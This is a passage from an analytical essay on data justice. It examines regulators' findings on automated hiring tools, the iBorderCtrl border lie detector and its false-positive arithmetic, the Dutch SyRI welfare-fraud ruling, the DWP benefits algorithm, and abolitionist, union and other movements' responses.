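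The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has addressed the worry about rubber-stamping. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO counts a decision as solely automated unless a person has the authority and competence to change it and can exercise real influence over it. British applicants can now more easily show that a decision was solely automated, but they have less power to prevent such decisions.

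This matters because employers often misjudge their own systems. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. These employers had volunteered, so they may not be typical.

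The ICO had earlier audited companies that make recruitment tools, with their consent, and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Many of the companies used the four-fifths rule as their minimum standard, which bears out the concern about exporting it. Several guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to test for bias. The auditors found the guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively. The method also works only for broad categories and cannot reveal a disability. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. One company had launched a product without a planned accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random".

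The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The audits covered data protection, however, and the published report does not measure how much discrimination the tools caused. The ICO also excluded emotion detection in video interviews from the audits.

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the EU. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including rules on data quality and human oversight. It classifies both recruitment software and lie detectors for border authorities as high-risk, and does not ban the lie detectors.

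### A lie detector at the border

iBorderCtrl was a project to detect lies at the EU's borders, funded by the EU with €4.5 million. As Warin (2019), in *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe*, reported, travellers at crossings in Hungary, Latvia and Greece could volunteer to answer questions from an animated border guard. The software analysed their faces and gave a human guard a score for how likely they were to be lying.

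Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, examined the evidence behind the lie detector. The developers had filmed 32 people, some of whom played liars with invented identities and soap powder in their suitcases as a pretend drug. In each of nine trials, the developers tested the model on one liar and one honest person who had been left out of its training data. On average, it was right about 74% of the time for the liars and 76% for the honest people, but its accuracy for the liar was 100% in five trials and 10% in another. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik suspect that the model had largely learned the peculiarities of the few people it was trained on. They also doubt that lying produces the same facial movements in everyone.

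They then accept the developers' figures for the sake of argument and ask what would happen at a real border, where most people are honest. Slides from AlgoRace, a Spanish project on racial discrimination and AI, give a simple version of the calculation. Of 1,000 travellers, suppose 10 lie. The system catches about 7 of them. It also wrongly flags 24.45% of the 990 honest travellers, or 242 people. The share of flagged travellers who are lying is:

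(0.7366 × 0.01) / (0.7366 × 0.01 + 0.2445 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

More than 97% of the people it flags as lying are therefore honest. If 5% of travellers lie, as the paper assumes, the share of flags that are correct rises to about 14%. For half to be correct, about one traveller in four would have to be lying.

This is a sound argument against treating a flag as evidence of guilt. It is less decisive against using the system as a first filter, since the guard would question flagged travellers further, and doctors often use screening tests that produce many false alarms. Even so, if the accuracy figures are right, which the authors give good reasons to doubt, the guard would have to question about 250 people to find 7 liars, and 3 other liars would pass through.

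They argue that if the system cannot do its official job, one should ask what function such projects serve in "the creation of subjects and management of populations". They conclude that it belongs to a way of governing that treats travellers as suspects and affects their rights and opportunities. The statistics make the question reasonable, but this political conclusion does not follow from them. A funding body might support a bad lie detector because it believed exaggerated claims. They rely mainly on other scholars' work on borders and AI for their view of the system's political role.

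Dencik told Warin that treating performance as the key issue is "a distraction". That is in tension with the paper, which devotes a lot of space to performance. But without the calculation, officials could much more easily dismiss the political argument by replying that the system catches liars.

### How much did Sánchez-Monedero's training matter?

Sánchez-Monedero's job is the first evidence of his influence. Cardiff University says his research fills the "knowledge gap" between social and media researchers and technology, and includes technological audits. His earlier work had prepared him for this. In a 2011 paper, he examined how to weigh a model's overall accuracy against its results for the category it recognises worst. HireVue's formula addresses a similar problem, but its categories are groups of people.

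Sánchez-Monedero was already using these technical ideas more than a year before the hiring study appeared. In his slides dated 10 October 2018, *Justicia social, algoritmos y aprendizaje automático en la era del 'Big Data'* ("Social justice, algorithms and machine learning in the age of 'Big Data'"), he set out the 0.8 ratio and an objective function with a term for the difference between two groups' errors (Sánchez-Monedero, 2018). He also warned about ignoring base rates, the mistake at the centre of the iBorderCtrl calculation. He added that statistical learning is always conservative by definition, which anticipates the objection about top performers.

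In the same slides, Sánchez-Monedero asks whether technical fixes and data ethics neutralise or depoliticise the problem. The written record does not suggest that the essay's position on this originated with him. Dencik, Hintz and Cable had proposed data justice in 2016, before he joined, and he cites them in the slides. In the hiring study, he and his co-authors warn that bias mitigation may neutralise challenges to inequality, and they credit the point partly to the post that Dencik published with Jansen and Metcalfe on 30 August 2018, six weeks before his talk. He may have discussed the idea with them by then.

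The essay gives little evidence of what Sánchez-Monedero's technical training added. He and Dencik cite none of his papers in it, not even the two they wrote together on hiring and borders. On the limits of debiasing they cite other scholars, including Gangadharan and Niklas, whom the hiring study had also cited. The clearest trace of his training is the argument about optimisation, for which the essay cites the same article by Zachary Lipton as the iBorderCtrl paper. Sánchez-Monedero probably knew that literature better than Dencik, but either could have added the reference. He is first author of the hiring and border papers and she is first author of the essay, but they do not state in any of the three who wrote which part.

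In his Durham slides, Sánchez Monedero dates the move "beyond privacy" to 2016 and the move "beyond algorithmic fairness" to 2020, the year of the hiring and border papers. By 2024, he was listing statistical bias among the technical distractions from relations of power, and complaining that people ignore the question of whether to build a system at all. His language was by then very close to Dencik's, so the two may well have influenced each other.

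The documents support the claim that Sánchez-Monedero gave the lab technical arguments for a position Dencik and others already held, which made that position harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the technology. The documents do not show that he originated the position or that the essay would have reached a different conclusion without him.

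## Welfare, policing and labour campaigns: how data justice is tied to social movements

A technical audit can show that a lie detector or hiring software works badly, but it can't determine who should decide what happens next. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero want the people who are harmed to define the problem, along with those who have long fought that kind of harm. Otherwise, they argue, technology companies will decide what counts as a problem and as a solution. They also want campaigning about data to spread beyond digital rights groups, though they admit this is more contentious.

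### Decentring technology

Much of this comes from Peña Gangadharan and Niklas's *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019). To "decentre" technology is to treat a data system as one of many ways a society discriminates, and to start from the people who are discriminated against rather than from the software. They also criticised data justice research, which they thought still put technology at the centre by looking for better ways to govern it.

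Researchers interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018. The four people in their pilot interviews did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so the researchers asked about technology and discrimination more generally. Groups working on poverty, racism or the rights of a minority brought up technology when it affected the people they served. One interviewee described a register of Roma people that local police in Sweden had created and that grew to cover the whole country. Another described migrants in Poland whose children lack a national identity number. The online form for nursery places won't accept a child without one, so the mother has to explain in person in broken Polish. A better form would help her, but the interviewees traced such problems to long-standing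 prejudices.

Peña Gangadharan and Niklas call this "seeing through" technology. Digital and consumer rights groups talked instead about harms to everyone, and one representative felt their group had no mandate to speak out against racism.

The interviews are good evidence that many anti-discrimination groups already decentre technology. They are weaker evidence for letting harmed people define the problem, because the interviewees were typically senior staff of professional organisations and few of them raised exclusion from political decisions as an issue.

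### SyRI and the British benefits algorithm

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Two or more public bodies asked the social affairs minister to run a project, and the ministry linked their files on matters such as work, fines, tax, property and housing. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, and more points for less likely ones. One official example was a person with several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. If the score passed a cut-off, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell that person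 about the report. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

The claimants included a committee of human rights lawyers, two civil liberties and privacy groups, an organisation that defends psychotherapy clients' privacy, and two writers. The National Client Participation Council, which represents people who deal with the benefits agencies, also sued. The trade union confederation FNV joined the case.

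On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion, but ruled against the legislation mainly because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government kept the model and its indicators secret, so people could hardly defend themselves against a report, and the judges could not tell whether people were being flagged for being poor or having an immigrant background. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data.

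The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data, and it left in place a separate provision that lets agencies pool data to fight fraud. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies and their partners.

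OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a clear victory, especially for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods. That describes the result fairly, but those residents had little part in defining the problem in court. The judges ruled the client council's claims inadmissible, although it was the claimant closest to people on benefits. The claimants also argued that the state could deal with fraud by demanding more proof when people apply, which would have put a new burden on every honest applicant.

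Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero list a second system as "successfully challenged", an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that they describe as targeting disabled people. That was premature, as the headline of the November 2021 *Guardian* article they cite reports only that campaigners had urged the department to reveal the algorithm. The campaigners were the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, which is run by disabled people. Their appeal for donations, *Help us fight the DWP's secret benefits algorithm*, explained that they had sent a legal letter asking for information and would go to court if the algorithm turned out to be unlawful.

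Foxglove, a non-profit that supported the coalition, reports the outcome in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. Over three years, it learned that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score, but that a human caseworker reviews every case without seeing the score. Caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair fraud investigations of disabled people, so the campaign did not have the case it had hoped to bring.

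Some doubt remains because Foxglove relied at least partly on the department's own account, which doesn't give the share of high scorers among the reviewed cases. If that share is larger than their share of all claimants, high scorers are more likely to face a review, even if the caseworker never sees a score.

This case complicates the idea that harmed people should define the problem. Disabled people know better than anyone what a fraud investigation does to them, and they had good reason to distrust a secret system. But they could not tell from that experience whether an algorithm had caused the investigation, because only the department had the information they needed to find out. The case fits the argument for decentring rather well. If caseworkers make the decisions, campaigners should look at the rules caseworkers follow as well as the software.

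According to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, the DWP has used machine learning since around 2022 to flag suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and it also gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) found that the department had disclosed very little about such tools. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, April 2026) quoted the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee, who wanted departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

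### Abolition in Los Angeles

The SyRI claimants won because the system lacked safeguards, but the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposes surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department, does not want safeguards. In 2020 the coalition and the group Free Radicals published a framework called "Algorithmic Ecology". The two groups argue that an algorithm exists to "operationalize the ideologies of the institutions of power", so campaigners should study what surrounds it.

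The framework has four layers, which are easiest to see with PredPol, the patrol software that Lum and Isaac tested on Oakland's drug arrests. Campaigners begin with the community, the people officers stop in the places the software marks. They then look at operations, such as how commanders use the maps, and at institutions, including the police, the vendor and the funders. The last layer is ideology, such as the belief that more patrols are the right answer to crime in a poor area. Dencik describes the framework as an organising tool whose ultimate goal is to dismantle the actors that create the harm.

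This explains why the coalition rejects attempts to fix the software. Even if engineers corrected PredPol's data so that it no longer reproduced past arrests, officers would still use the software to decide where to stop people. Better software might also make the practice easier to defend. Abolitionists want cities to stop paying for such systems and spend the money on the communities that the police target.

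In April 2019 the police ended LASER, which ranked people as "chronic offenders" and marked zones for extra patrols, after an inspector general found that officers had applied its criteria inconsistently. They stopped using PredPol a year later. The coalition had campaigned against both, but the police chief, Michel Moore, said he dropped PredPol because of its cost during the pandemic. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed, and cancelling the software to save money did not mean that Moore accepted the case for abolition. The coalition has since argued that the department's newer "data-informed" policing continues the old practices under another name.

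### Labour and other movements

Unions have mostly been less hostile to data systems themselves. The essay describes a growing concern about the quality of work and labour's position relative to capital, as well as the familiar fear that machines will take jobs. UNI Global Union, an international federation, has proposed data rights for workers, and unions across Europe have campaigned for a "right to disconnect" outside working hours.

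In 2021, Dencik proposed "data justice unionism", a broader programme in which unions would connect digital rights with social and economic rights and form coalitions with other movements. The FNV's part in the SyRI case predates the term but is a good example, because the dispute concerned welfare rather than any one workplace.

If a warehouse sets each worker a picking target, a data right might let a worker obtain the record of her speed and correct a mistake in it, but she would still have to meet the target. A union can bargain over the target itself, or over whether managers may use the record to discipline people. Dencik reports that many unions are moving in this direction, and argues that workplaces with works councils or co-determination laws, which give employees a formal say in management decisions, cope much better with data systems. The study she cites for this covers Germany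 and Norway, where unions are relatively strong, so its findings are less useful to workers elsewhere. Workplace bargaining also does little for applicants whom hiring software rejects, because they never join the workforce that bargains.

The essay also covers movements that want to keep or control data. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition has worked with residents to identify harms from the data that public institutions collect about them. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative preserved vulnerable scientific data after Donald Trump's election in 2016. The Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement demands that Indigenous peoples decide how others collect and use data about them.

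### Solidarity and the case for collective remedies

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero think that all these campaigns depend on solidarity and that datafication threatens it, an argument they take from Oscar Gandy. People usually organise around an experience they know they share, such as a bad landlord or a low wage. A data system breaks people's behaviour into separate measurements and groups people by whichever measurements predict a given outcome. Two people with the same high score may have nothing else in common and may not know they share it. If such groupings increasingly determine how institutions treat people, fewer people will see their troubles as shared.

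The SyRI case supports part of Gandy's argument, because people did not know the system had flagged them. But the government applied it to whole neighbourhoods, and neighbours can recognise a common grievance. Data can also create solidarity. Some of the anti-discrimination groups that Peña Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed wanted more statistics on minorities. One interviewee said Muslims and people of African descent push for data collection "because they realize that their realities are ignored". Gandy's argument applies best to secret scores that cut across existing communities, and the essay provides no evidence of how often such scores have weakened a movement.

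In her 2025 article, Dencik puts collectivity at the centre of data justice. She argues that the usual responses to datafication in Europe turn justice into a matter for individuals and markets. Data protection gives rights to individual data subjects. Companies and some campaigners present ethical technology as a competitive advantage, and the EU's AI Act treats harms as risks to manage while Europe builds a market for AI. She thinks such measures can do some good but can also make harmful systems look legitimate.

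Dencik draws an alternative from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who objected that John Rawls confined justice to public institutions. Cohen thought it should also govern how people treat one another in the rest of life. Dencik combines this with a Marxist emphasis on exploitation and a feminist emphasis on giving people power over the conditions in which they make choices. The most practical part comes from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Since one person's consent cannot control what institutions infer about other people, Viljoen wants democratic institutions to weigh the competing interests of everyone affected.

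SyRI is an awkward case for this argument, because the claimants won by invoking a human right to private life. Dencik acknowledges the victory and accepts that human rights can cover more of people's lives than data protection does. She adds that human rights work has traditionally focused on the individual and favoured civil and political rights over social and economic ones.

The SyRI judgment partly supports Dencik. The Hague District Court did not object in principle to using the system only in poor districts. The government might have been able to continue if it had published the indicators and appointed an independent reviewer, so the ruling left open why the state should look for fraud in those districts. But the lawsuit used an individual right collectively, and it stopped the system. The court rejected the claims of both individual claimants as inadmissible and ruled in favour of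 organisations, and its decision covers everyone whose interests those organisations represent. Dencik's argument therefore works better as a warning against relying on rights alone than as a reason to avoid them.

### Objections

Refusal gives little guidance if an institution is going to build a system anyway. A welfare agency that scraps its algorithm must still decide which claims to check, whether at random, by fixed rules or on a caseworker's hunch. These methods would burden different people, and demanding abolition doesn't settle which one to use. Abolitionists can reply that systems that look inevitable can often be stopped. SyRI, for example, ended even though the Dutch government had written it into law. People can also refuse a system and still try to limit its damage. The essay mentions technical work on "counter-optimising", or building tools that protect affected people from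 a system's goals. A union can likewise oppose monitoring software and still negotiate limits on it. But data justice offers no rule for when to move from refusal to negotiation, and campaigners who negotiate too early may help to legitimise the system.

The movements also disagree with one another. Groups that want statistics on minorities clash with privacy groups that want governments to collect less data. The Detroit coalition favours municipal ownership of some technology, while the Los Angeles coalition wants a public authority to give up its tools. GISWatch's *Points on digital justice* finds similar disagreement over the related term "digital justice", which some campaigners understand as anti-capitalist and a city programme in Portland, Oregon, has adopted as official policy. Peña Gangadharan and Niklas reply that injustice has several causes and needs several approaches. That is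 reasonable when groups work on different problems, but not when they want opposite things from the same database, because somebody then has to choose between the conflicting demands of "those who bear the harm".

A third criticism is that the concept grew mainly out of European and North American debates. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a review for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. They credit the Cardiff group with pathbreaking work but find that early research neglected non-Western ideas such as Ubuntu, an African tradition in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. They also argue that treating big data as unprecedented hides older practices, such as using records to manage enslaved workers in the United States. The gap was already narrowing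 by then, as researchers had applied data justice to policing in Iran and earthquake relief in Nepal, among other cases.

Leslie and colleagues tried to widen the concept by working with 12 partner organisations, including CIPESA and WOUGNET in Uganda, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, and Internet Bolivia. They propose six "pillars" for thinking about a data system: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. To make these practical, they add questions for researchers, policymakers, developers and affected communities.

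They also ran an online survey, which shows how hard it is to hear from the people concerned. It drew 28 responses, including the partners' own, from 13 countries, and 21 respondents held an advanced degree. Twenty-six agreed with Linnet Taylor's definition of data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" through their data, though some still objected that it made people passive objects of data collection. After seeing examples of activism, respondents more often described data justice with words such as "power", "sovereignty" and "agency", possibly only because the examples had suggested them.

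Applying the pillars to SyRI would have raised useful questions, such as who could see the indicators and whether residents had any say in the projects. It would not have determined whether the government should use the system. Leslie and colleagues intend the pillars as prompts for reflection rather than a definition or a test. At the Internet Governance Forum later that year, Research ICT Africa convened a roundtable on how to turn data justice into "actionable frameworks". Tennison's *IGF 2022 How can data justice be realised practically?* describes a session that took a global South perspective and covered how individual rights relate to collective ones, the same problem Dencik took up in 2025.
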